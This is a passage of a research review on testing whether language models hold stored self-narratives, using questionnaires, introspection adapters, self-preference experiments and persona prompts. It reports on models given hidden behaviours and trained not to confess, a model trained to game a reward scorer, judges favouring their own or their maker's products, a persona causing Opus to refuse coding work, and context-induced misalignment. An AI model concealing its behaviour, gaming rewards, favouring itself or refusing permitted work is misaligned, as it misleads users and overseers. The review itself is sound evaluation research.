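Researchers can look for such an account directly by giving a model a questionnaire about its character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models a standard inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits and a questionnaire on self-control. They then compared the answers with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In another, it answers a moral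 dilemma and then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measure stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans would predict, which is close to chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, but neither was statistically distinguishable from chance.

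Han and colleagues also gave the models persona prompts. The questionnaire answers made it easy to tell which models had received an "agreeable" persona, but their willingness to give in to the user mostly did not, because the prompt barely changed that behaviour.

These findings are a good reason not to interpret a model's questionnaire answers as one would a person's. They don't rule out a connection between self-description and behaviour, because the test was only whether that connection resembles the one found in people. A model that calls itself agreeable might soften its criticism but still not change its mind about a moral dilemma. A better test would use the model's own account to predict which behaviours should change, and then check those.

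### Training models to report planted behaviours

Models report on themselves more accurately when researchers train them to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known quirk, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights) across all the copies so that each would describe its own quirk. They hope the adapter will also get a new model to describe a quirk that nobody has disclosed.

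Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that earlier researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. An automated investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Much simpler adapters also worked to some extent. One that only added a fixed vector at a single layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct reports. This suggests that the information was already in the network and the adapter mainly helped the model report it. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about itself that the model couldn't have derived from its training data.

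The adapter also produces many false reports, often by attributing quirks from its training to the model it is describing. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on seven behaviours implanted in Qwen3-14B. It reported some almost perfectly and missed others completely. For those it missed, more than 95% of its answers described a wrong behaviour.

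Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a new adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on neutral prompts to find a direction for the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A further term in the training objective stops the model from acting out the behaviour, such as replying in French when it should be describing a habit of replying in French. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. When they used a random direction instead, the model didn't report the behaviour. But because the method steers the activations towards the behaviour, it can't show that the model would have used that information without help. It also requires the fine-tuning data, and there is no comparable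 dataset for a self-narrative that a model picked up by accident.

Planted behaviours are unusually easy targets because researchers choose one, train it in over a short period and know the correct description. A natural tendency may develop over all of post-training, resemble those of other models, and have no agreed description to check against. Shenoy and colleagues tested one part of this difference by applying an adapter to behaviours that the base model already had when the adapter was trained. Correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, still above the untrained rate of zero.

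Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied behaviours closer to natural ones. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and published online. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither on a given subject. Without special training, the fine-tuned Qwen models they tested were right 13% of the time and the Gemma models 29%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 65% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma.

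Their best adapter raised the scores to 73% and 61% for models it hadn't seen. When the subjects were also new, it scored 56% and 52%, compared with 48% and 51% for always giving the most common answer. A probe that read the same internal states was often about as accurate. So training helps models report unplanned side effects, but when both the model and the subject are new, the results for Gemma are barely better than always giving the most common answer. Even these side effects are recent changes that can be compared with an earlier state, which isn't true of a chat model's basic account of itself.

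### Correct answers without self-access

A model may report its internal state correctly without having access to that state. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes this argument formally. If a model reports a state accurately in every context researchers have tried, but the state never varied independently of the prompt, then a mechanism that uses only the prompt could produce the same reports with the same probabilities. Collecting more accurate reports of the same kind can't show whether the model is using its internal state or only the prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the state while keeping the prompt fixed, and change the prompt while keeping the state fixed.

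The accompanying experiment is less convincing than the argument. It used steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three small open models. The researchers recorded how a steered model answered questions, then asked the unsteered model what it would say under a named emotion. Without examples, its predictions shared slightly more words with the steered answers for that emotion than with those for a different one. After it saw four examples from the different emotion, its predictions shared slightly more words with that emotion's answers instead. This shift occurred in all three models but was small, covering about 14% of the distance between the two sets of steered answers in Llama, where it was largest. The unsteered model also had no unusual state to inspect, so the experiment tests predictions about a hypothetical more than reports of a present state.

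By this standard, Betley and colleagues have good evidence that something in the weights influences the report, because their two fine-tuned models gave opposite answers to the same question. The self-predictions in *Strangers to Themselves* offer little evidence of this, because they fit other models almost as well as the model that made them.

### What an interview can miss

Even an accurate self-description may not be the one that guides a model's other work. Post-training includes many examples of how an assistant should talk about itself, and Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that these produce models' stock claims in interviews that they are helpful and harmless. A model's behavior in code review may come from quite different examples. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system. With their adapter, the model's self-reports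 included 16 of its 52 habits but never the aim that connected them, obtaining high scores. Likewise, the timid code reviewer might describe itself as a confident senior engineer, which would neither prove nor disprove that an implicit account of being a junior employee affects its verdicts.

Asking a model about itself is also a cue that can change the account it gives. When Blandfort and Pawar first described the reward-hacking test to a small Gemini model, it predicted on average that it would reward-hack 75% of the time. When they explained how the test worked, including that the high-scoring answer was wrong, its prediction fell to zero. Questions about a model's own workings can also shift its persona, so researchers need evidence gathered while it does the task. They could tell the model that it is a different model and give it the same task, or use a decoder to read its activations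 as it works.

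## Behavioural tests on tasks that never mention the model

Asking a model about itself can change the account it gives, so some researchers give it unrelated tasks and infer its self-narrative from the results. The largest such study tested a very simple self-narrative, that whatever "I" refers to is good. It found very large effects, but only when the context told the model who it was or contained words like "me".

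### Word association with and without an identity

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and sixteen words, half positive ("love", "success") and half negative ("war", "failure"), and must put one of the names after each word. A response that gives GPT every positive word and Gemini every negative one scores 1 for GPT, the reverse scores 0, and no preference scores 0.5.

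Study 1 ran the task 80 times per pair of names on the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three models favoured their own names, with average scores from 0.87 to 0.98. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average score's distance from 0.5 divided by the standard deviation across runs. It ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

Study 2 repeated the task with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use to query a model, and the preference disappeared. In 240 runs per pair, the model averaged 0.51 against Claude (*d* = 0.03) and 0.53 against Gemini (*d* = 0.06). Yet almost every response in the Claude pairing favoured one side, with 120 favouring GPT, 118 favouring Claude and two ties. The researchers balanced the order of the names, so a habit of favouring whichever came first could produce this pattern.

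The difference probably arises because ChatGPT's website adds a system prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT" and the API does not. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

### Identity swaps

Study 3 restored the system prompt line that states the model's identity. One condition gave the true identity, and the other used an identity swap, which tells the model that it is a different model while keeping the task the same. Each score is an average over 240 runs.

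| Model and preference | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 (*d* = 2.1) | 0.002 (*d* = −37.5) |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.912 (*d* = 1.6) | 0.004 (*d* = −26.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 (*d* = 7.1) | 0.556 (*d* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.895 (*d* = 1.4) | 0.118 (*d* = −1.5) |

The preference followed the assigned identity in every comparison, although Gemini's preference over GPT only fell to about chance. GPT-4o's *d* reached −37.5 because its answers barely varied (standard deviation 0.013). When a model answers one prompt repeatedly, *d* measures how repeatable the answer is as much as how strong the preference is, so the change in the average score is easier to interpret.

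Existing opinions about the rival models can't explain the swap. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was "Kingo", an invented model, its score for GPT over Kingo fell from 0.923 to 0.001. Gemini's equivalent score fell from 0.915 to 0.055. Four open models from other developers also shifted towards the assigned identity, though DeepSeek still slightly preferred its own name (0.61) when told it was Mistral.

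The name therefore came from the prompt, but the rule that one's own name goes with good words must have come from somewhere else. Lehr and colleagues think the rule is a stored association between "me" and "good". They tested two alternative explanations, priming and role-play.

To test priming, they wrote system prompts that named a model but denied the identity, such as "You are not ChatGPT". If the name alone caused the preference, denying the identity should work about as well as asserting it. The effects were much smaller than in Study 3, so priming can't be the whole explanation. But their direction depended on the wording. In four of the six experiments, the prompt also said that the model was a different one, and preference for the denied name tended to fall, significantly in three. In the other two, the prompt contained only the denial, and preference for the denied name rose. Mentioning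 a name seems to increase preference for it a little when nothing else in the prompt supplies an identity.

Lehr and colleagues tested for role-play by adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". Gemini's preference didn't change, and GPT-4o's fell only from 0.943 to 0.835. They conclude that the models weren't just playing a part, since an actor asked to be neutral should be neutral. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Kingo, because the prompt still told the model to be ChatGPT and the task still required a name after every word. GPT-4o also explained in one published response that it had used each model's "general perceived brand persona", which sounds more like a guess at the expected answer than a bias it couldn't control.

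Another version replaced the names with pronouns and, in one condition, had no system prompt. GPT-4o paired "me" words with good words almost every time (0.98 and 1.00 for two sets of pronouns), and Gemini usually did (0.81 and 0.78). So the association doesn't depend on an assigned identity. But it may not be about the model, because the alternatives included "not me" and "other", and people generally write about themselves more favourably than about others. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may come from pre-training. One could check by having the model do the task as a fictional character. If it still pairs "me" words with good words, the association applies to any speaker, not specifically to the model.

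### Companies, job candidates and medical chatbots

Study 4 used the word task to compare companies and their chief executives. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google under its true identity (0.98) and Google to OpenAI when the prompt said it was Gemini (0.10). Executives' existing reputations mattered more. Even as ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman's score was 0.38, and it fell to 0.09 when the prompt said the model was Gemini.

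Study 5 used tasks closer to ordinary work. The researchers posed as managers and asked for ratings on seven-point scales. One request concerned a marketing job applicant with two years' experience, whose file mentioned that he thought one AI model would revolutionise life on Earth and another was overrated. The other requests concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one model instead of its competitor. Each condition had 240 queries, for a total of 11,520.

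Under its true identity, GPT-4o rated the applicant who praised GPT at 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98 (*d* = 0.76). Under the Gemini identity, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12 (*d* = −0.28). The medical chatbot's scores changed most. As ChatGPT, the model rated the GPT version's safety 0.15 points higher than the Gemini version's (*d* = 0.41). As Gemini, it rated the GPT version's safety 0.55 points lower (*d* = −1.84).

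The identity line significantly changed the relative ratings in 11 of the 12 experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less partial than GPT-4o and rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot above a Gemini-powered one even when it had its true identity. Across both models, a randomly chosen rating of the option matching the assigned identity was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option about 66% of the time. Most differences were a fraction of a point, but they could decide a close ranking.

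None of these conditions is fully uncued:

| Condition | Identity statement | Mention of the model in the task | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: websites | Yes, from the company | Its name | Yes |
| Study 2: API | No | Its name | No |
| Studies 3 and 4: word tasks | Yes, true or false | Its name, company or chief executive | Mostly follows the statement |
| Study 5: applied judgements | Yes, true or false | Its name, in the file | Mostly follows the statement |
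| Pronouns without a system prompt | No | "Me" words | Yes |

Study 2 is the closest to an uncued task that includes a model's name, and it found no effect. That result may not apply to newer models. Lehr and colleagues also questioned four reasoning models through their APIs without a system prompt, and these named the right model family in 314 of 320 answers. The researchers left them out of the later studies because they wanted models whose identity was easy to change. A model that already identifies itself correctly would be a better subject for finding a latent self-narrative. If it favoured its own name in Study 2's task, the identity would have to come from the weights.

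### Blind grading

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, and several earlier studies found that such judges favour their own work. It is hard to tell whether this is self-preference, because the work may be better or may suit the judge's taste. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by having models choose story elements instead of writing stories. Ten recent models each chose 20 elements from the same list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections on seven-point scales. The choices still differed by model. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

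When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 points with those two judges included, but another analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by judge found no significant self-preference.

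The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whoever had made the selection. Actual authorship made almost no difference (0.02 points). When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for overall quality and novelty but lowered them for feasibility, a drop that a self-narrative of "my work is good" doesn't predict.

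As in Study 2, there was a clear effect with the cue but not without it. But a model can favour its own work only if it recognises it, and these judges may not have recognised their own selections. The blind result is therefore good evidence against a preference for familiar choices, but weaker evidence against a stored self-preference.

The same precaution applies to the experimenter's grading. Suppose researchers want to know whether a self-narrative makes code reviews timid. Graders who know which reviews came from the "junior employee" condition may find timidity because they expect it, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that labels easily sway model graders too. The researchers should remove the condition, the model's name, and phrases like "as a junior developer" that would reveal the condition. They should then shuffle the reviews and have graders record whether each one blocks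 the change.

### Predictions from one narrative

Self-preference is an unusually easy self-narrative to test. Researchers can test for others with a consistency test. They derive predictions for several unrelated tasks from a single hypothesised narrative, then check whether the model deviates from the norm on all of them together.

For the junior employee, researchers could give the model three tasks and change only the rank of the person involved:

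- In code review, it should object less to a bug from the chief engineer than to the same bug from an intern.
- In editing, it should make fewer changes to a director's memo than to an assistant's.
- In business advice, it should be more willing to support a risky product launch if the director wants it.

The last task is the most useful because a generally cautious model would resist the launch no matter who wanted it. For each task, the researchers would compute the difference in the model's behaviour between the two versions, then subtract the cross-model baseline, which is the difference that other models show, to get the model's deviation. If they have many models or training checkpoints, they can then test whether those with a large deviation on one task also have large deviations on the others. With a single model, they can only count how many deviations go in the predicted direction.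 If the tasks were independent, three out of three would do so by chance one time in eight, and six out of six one time in 64.

These probabilities mean little if the researchers choose the narrative after seeing the results, since almost any set of deviations will fit some narrative. Han and colleagues avoided this by using earlier research on people to set the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) developed a questionnaire for language models and, as another safeguard, used runs 1 to 15 for exploration and runs 16 to 30 for confirmation.

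Each task also needs a fresh conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured the link between models' self-reports and their behaviour, both within one session and across separate sessions. Across separate sessions, the link disappeared for giving in to the user and weakened for honesty, but it held up for a risk-taking card game and a test of implicit bias. Some apparent consistency may therefore come from a model matching what it said earlier in the conversation.

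### How stable models' traits are

A model's traits are fairly stable when researchers repeat the same task, less so when they reword it, and often unstable when they change the task.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), each model faced 90 repeated decisions, 30 under each condition. Most models decided consistently within each of three tasks, but Grok 4 was noticeably more variable in two of them.

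Rewording a prompt has mixed effects on models' answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity of 42 models' responses to open-ended prompts, and found an average of 0.821 for repeats of the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked each multiple-choice question in six wordings, and only a minority of models kept the same answer throughout. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to the original and paraphrased versions of a 62-item political questionnaire correlated at 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language, but the wording could still substantially change the measured shift in a model's political position between languages. Small changes in many answers can add up if they go in the same direction.

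*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports that Tosato and colleagues found personality scores to be unstable when they changed the order of the items, the wording or the earlier conversation. *CAPE* (2025) offers a way to measure such effects separately. It tests three variants each of the temperature (the randomness of the output), the instructions, the wording of the questions, and the wording and order of the answer options, and compares the results with three unchanged runs.

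Evidence across different tasks is less encouraging. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences of three models in dedicated questions and in strategic games. In the questions, the models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but the preferences inferred from their moves in the games gave it less.

Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied 9,191 attempts by six coding agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt by twelve features, such as the share of steps spent editing files, and trained a classifier to predict success from them. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction and measured how similar these contributions were between attempts, where 1 means an identical pattern. An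 agent using Llama-405B scored 0.35 for repeated attempts at the same problem but 0.07 across problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 and 0.83. These are old models, and the Llama agents all used the same surrounding software, which may account for part of the gap. The gap also disappeared when they compared the features directly, so the result depends heavily on how similarity is defined.

A failed consistency test therefore has at least two explanations. The model may have no such self-narrative, or the narrative may matter only in some kinds of task.

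### Unreliable measures and small effects

Noise is a third explanation. If a score changes a lot when researchers measure it again, it can't correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

*r*<sub>corrected</sub> = *r*<sub>observed</sub> / √(reliability<sub>1</sub> × reliability<sub>2</sub>)

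Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, such as scores from two halves of the prompts. Suppose timidity in code review and timidity in business advice correlate at 0.20 across models, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.37. That would be respectable by human standards, since *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a correlation of around 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour.

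The correction enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate, so it can't make a non-significant correlation significant. The reliabilities must also account for the relevant noise. Repeating the same prompt may give a reliability of 0.9 for a score that changes completely under paraphrase, so calculating reliability across different wordings is better.

Small effects also require large samples. Suppose a model approves buggy code 10% of the time, and researchers want to detect a rise to 13%. They want an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real (the power of the test) and use a two-sided 5% significance level. The number of samples needed in each condition is

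*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

or about 3,540 for the two conditions together. With 240 samples per condition, the number Lehr and colleagues used, the same test would reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 19%.

The formula assumes independent samples, but 20 reviews of the same piece of code are not independent. If their results correlate at 0.1 and each condition uses different code, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 5,100 reviews of about 260 pieces of code per condition. Using the same code in both conditions usually reduces this number, because researchers can then compare reviews of the same piece across conditions.

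### Negative-control tasks

A negative-control task is one that the self-narrative should leave unchanged but a rival explanation might not. One of Study 5's experiments shows why such a task is needed. Under its true identity, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a rating of 4.91 to the applicant who praised Gemini and 4.85 to the one who praised GPT. Under the ChatGPT identity, it gave them 4.60 and 4.79. The swap changed which applicant it preferred, but it also lowered the average rating across both applicants by about 0.18 points. Anyone who had tested only the applicant who praised Gemini would have mistaken this general drop for favouritism. Lehr and colleagues avoided the mistake by comparing the changes in the two applicants' ratings. An applicant who mentioned no AI model would have been a useful further control.

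Tests for self-preference need a control for brand recognition. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models recommended skincare products from sets of ten with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from fictional brands, and never chose a fictional one. So if ChatGPT recommends OpenAI's products over those of an unknown start-up, the reason may be brand recognition. A suitable control is a choice between a famous and an obscure brand of face cream. If the model favours the famous brand just as strongly there, its preference for OpenAI is not evidence of self-preference.

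For the junior-employee narrative, researchers could add control tasks that give the model no reason to defer, such as sorting a list or multiplying numbers. Errors on these tasks would suggest that the manipulation had made the model perform worse in general. The controls need enough samples, because a small sample can easily miss a real change.

### Why consistency is not enough

Suppose the model passes all of these checks and is timid in code review, editing and advice. It might have a self-narrative of being a junior employee that makes it defer to people in all three tasks. Alternatively, training might have made it deferential without giving it any account of itself. Either would produce the same correlations.

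Traits tend to change together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts, examples and training to produce 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models. The traits fell into three clusters that were very similar across the models, with similarity scores of at least 0.92, while random data rarely scored above 0.58. Changing one trait may therefore change several others even without a self-narrative.

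Behaviours can correlate across models for even simpler reasons, such as differences in model size or age. In *CogBattery* (2026), a single component explained 39% of the variation among 54 models on a set of cognitive tasks, and it correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* found that newer agents plan more (*r* = 0.42) and write less as if working alongside the reader (*r* = −0.68), probably because of changes in post-training. If newer models are also more timid in both code review and advice, timidity in the two tasks will correlate even if neither is related to the models' accounts of themselves.

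More specific predictions can rule out some explanations that don't involve a self-narrative, but not all of them. General caution doesn't explain why a model would support a director's risky launch, but a learned habit of agreeing with senior people does. Almost any pattern of behaviour that a self-narrative predicts could also come from a trait that involves no self-reference. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the model's account of itself and check whether its behaviour changes to match. An identity swap does this with a persona prompt, so the result may depend more on the new text than on anything the model had stored.

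## Telling a stored self-narrative from the effect of the prompt

A biography in the system prompt can change how a model writes code, even if the biography contains no instructions about coding. A researcher who overlooks such text could mistake its effect for a self-narrative that the model learned in training. To avoid this, researchers have to find cues like this in the context and measure their effect separately.

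### Biographies that change the work

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on twelve programming tasks under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others were biographies of Maya, an engineer who likes structure; Ron, a minimalist engineer; and Linnea, a research librarian. Each model did each task five times under each prompt, for 480 completions in all, and automated tests checked the code.

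Salomon and colleagues intended Linnea as a control. Her biography was as long as the engineers' but had no engineering in it, so it would show whether a long biography alone mattered. It had the largest effect on correctness. Opus passed an average of 92% of the test cases with the neutral prompt and 67% with Linnea's biography. In 55 of 60 answers it added a disclaimer, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 answers contained no code. GPT-5.5 produced no disclaimers with the same biography, and its score barely changed (97% to 95%).

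Anyone who saw only Opus's answers might conclude that it had learned in training to regard itself as unqualified to program. All 12 refusals came from three tasks that asked for new code from a specification, so a study that used only debugging tasks would have missed them. The 48 answers with code scored about 0.84 on average, so the refusals account for most of the fall in score.

Salomon and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, and two of the main results come from that plan:

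- The personas affected the two models differently. For output length in tokens, the interaction between persona and model had *p* = 0.008 on all the data, just inside their threshold of 0.0083. It had *p* = 0.00003 after they excluded six GPT-5.5 outputs that had hit the length limit.
- The librarian prompt was not equivalent to the neutral prompt for Opus. The effect sizes were −0.81 for correctness and −0.90 for length. The same test was inconclusive for GPT-5.5.

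The disclaimers and refusals are exploratory results, because the researchers defined and counted them after seeing the answers. The disclaimers are still hard to dismiss because Opus produced them in at least three of five runs on every task and GPT-5.5 never did. The difference in correctness between the models is less certain, because it was highly significant in the planned analysis but not significant in a later check that accounted for the similarity of answers to the same task (*p* = 0.12).

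Ron's biography mentioned that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and both models wrote less as Ron (30% fewer characters for Opus, 25% for GPT-5.5). They may have inferred this from his character or followed the hint. Linnea's biography contained no hint about coding or declining work, so Opus must have inferred the behaviour from her identity.

Much shorter descriptions can also have large effects. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users had given a model both a role, such as cardiologist, and a task. They wrote each request with and without the role, and discarded those that still hinted at the role without it. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on commas.

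The role reduced the share of answers that met every constraint in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Ratings of expert depth rose clearly in six models and hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. Two requests for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Without the phrase, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With it, the model chose a method suited to data with few sepsis cases and warned that the standard fluid treatment could endanger patients with brain injuries.

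Some effects of a persona are indirect. In most models, answers written in a role also contained slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations, but this difference disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, while the effect on constraints remained. A study of whether a self-narrative makes a model boastful would need the same adjustment, because a longer answer has more room for boasts. It should also report the unadjusted result, since the self-narrative might have made the answer longer.

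### Personas that leave little trace

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a persona has no effect because the output doesn't show it. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a description of one of four AI researchers. The description was a single line, a profile another model wrote from memory, or a profile a tool called mimeo compiled from the person's public work. Four judge models then read the answers and guessed which of the four researchers' descriptions Claude had been given, so chance was 25%.

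On six short, open requests, such as one for a research agenda, the judges were right 63% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge and the type of description. Kassis then attached about 7,000 characters of background material to the same requests. Accuracy fell by an average of 20 points for the one-line persona, 18 for the profile from memory and 23 for the mimeo profile, but stayed above chance. On engineering tasks such as code review, which came with their own materials, the judges identified the mimeo persona only 25% to 31% of the time, close to chance.

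The added task material may have reduced the persona's influence on the answer, which is the more natural explanation, or it may have left the persona just as strong but made the judges' job harder, since they read the material too. Kassis could have separated these explanations by showing the judges the short request in both conditions. The results also depended on the wording of the judges' question. When an earlier version let them answer "none of them", they identified the right expert only 6% to 13% of the time, mostly because of how readily they chose "none".

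A persona that judges can't recognise could still affect decisions. The engineering tasks were a weak test of this because the model found 94% to 97% of the planted problems in every condition, even with no persona, which left little room for improvement. The personas did affect the answers when Kassis asked about obscure positions the researchers had taken. Without a persona, the model never gave a wrong position on these 20 questions. With the one-line persona or the profile from memory, it gave one to four wrong positions, depending on the grader. These personas made Claude Sonnet too ready to answer, unlike Linnea's biography, which made Opus too ready to decline a task.

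A model can also change its voice without changing its behaviour. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues separately measured how fully a model speaks as a persona and how much its behaviour shifts on prompts that involve values. Most of their combinations of model, persona and method scored high on voice and low on behavioural change. This is another reason to score a code review by its verdict rather than its tone.

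### Personas built from examples

A context can also give a model an identity without a persona prompt or any training. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, using individually harmless facts such as his favourite music or where he was born. They then asked the model for its name and other personal details. With about six facts in the context, the model answered as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to a dinner party, fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53.

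They explain the result with the same Bayesian reasoning as the persona selection model, applied to the context instead of the training data. If every fact adds the same amount *a* to the log-odds of the persona, and the odds are even at *k*<sub>0</sub> facts, its probability after *k* facts is

P(*k*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*k* − *k*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

The curve is S-shaped, so a few facts have little effect and a few more can abruptly change the model's identity. In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that the probability passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, even when the model had fully adopted them. The change in values therefore depends on who the facts describe and isn't just a side effect of an odd conversation.

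Examples of bad behaviour can have a similar effect without a biography. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in the context can make models misaligned more broadly. They observed this on harmless, unrelated questions in four model families.

Examples in a prompt don't reproduce every effect of training. Training on archaic bird names made a model write as if it were in the nineteenth century, but Berczi and colleagues found essentially no shift when they put up to 90 of the names in the prompt as examples. They suspect that examples can evoke a persona only if it is a coherent character that is well represented in the pre-training data.

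It is also unclear how deeply a model adopts such a persona. Berczi and colleagues told a commenter that persona induction by examples is largely role-play, because the models infer that the user wants them to take on a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) offer some evidence for this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave models the personas of historical figures and used probes to measure whether the models represented particular claims as true. System prompts and biographical examples changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe scores. Still, false claims the character would have believed scored somewhat closer to true than equally false claims the character would have rejected.

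To test whether the biographical examples mattered, Sturgeon and colleagues also tried neutral facts of the same length and a mixture of facts from different people's lives. Neither reproduced the full effect. The mixture is a particularly useful control because it keeps the biographical style but removes the coherent identity.

The main concern for tests of latent self-narratives is that a few facts in the context may be enough to change the model's behavior. In a long working session, a user might easily make half a dozen remarks that treat the assistant as a new hire. Those remarks could make the model review code timidly, even if the system prompt is empty and training played no part.

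### How cues enter unnoticed

An identity swap changes the model's identity on purpose, so the researchers at least know what the cue is. Other cues may get into an experiment by accident. The table gives examples for a study of timid code review.

| Hidden cue | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | The website adds a description of the assistant | Use the API with no system prompt |
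| Earlier turns | The model called its last review "only a beginner's opinion" | Start every task in a fresh context |
| Stored memory | A saved note records that the user calls the assistant "the intern" | Turn memory off |
| Shared vocabulary | The repository's guidelines discuss junior staff | Paraphrase the text, or apply the same description to a third person |
| Amount of added text | The persona prompt is 300 words longer than the neutral one | Add an irrelevant biography of the same length |
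| Signs of a test | A comment marks the bug as deliberate | Remove the signs and use realistic requests |

Default system prompts can matter a lot, as Lehr and colleagues showed when GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared in the API. Companies also change these prompts, so results from a website may not be comparable across months. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, ChatGPT's first system prompt began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI", and OpenAI rewrote the opening in January 2023 to address the model as "You". With open models, researchers should also inspect the final text that reaches the network, because some chat templates insert a system prompt when the user supplies none.

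**Earlier turns.** A model's previous answers can affect later ones, even on unrelated subjects. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions shifted a model's later answers about safety. Long conversations also complicate paired studies. Ji and colleagues used the same simulated user with and without the persona, but that user responded to the model's replies, so the conversations diverged. Only the first turn is a clean comparison of the two prompts. Kassis avoided the problem by starting a new session for every run.

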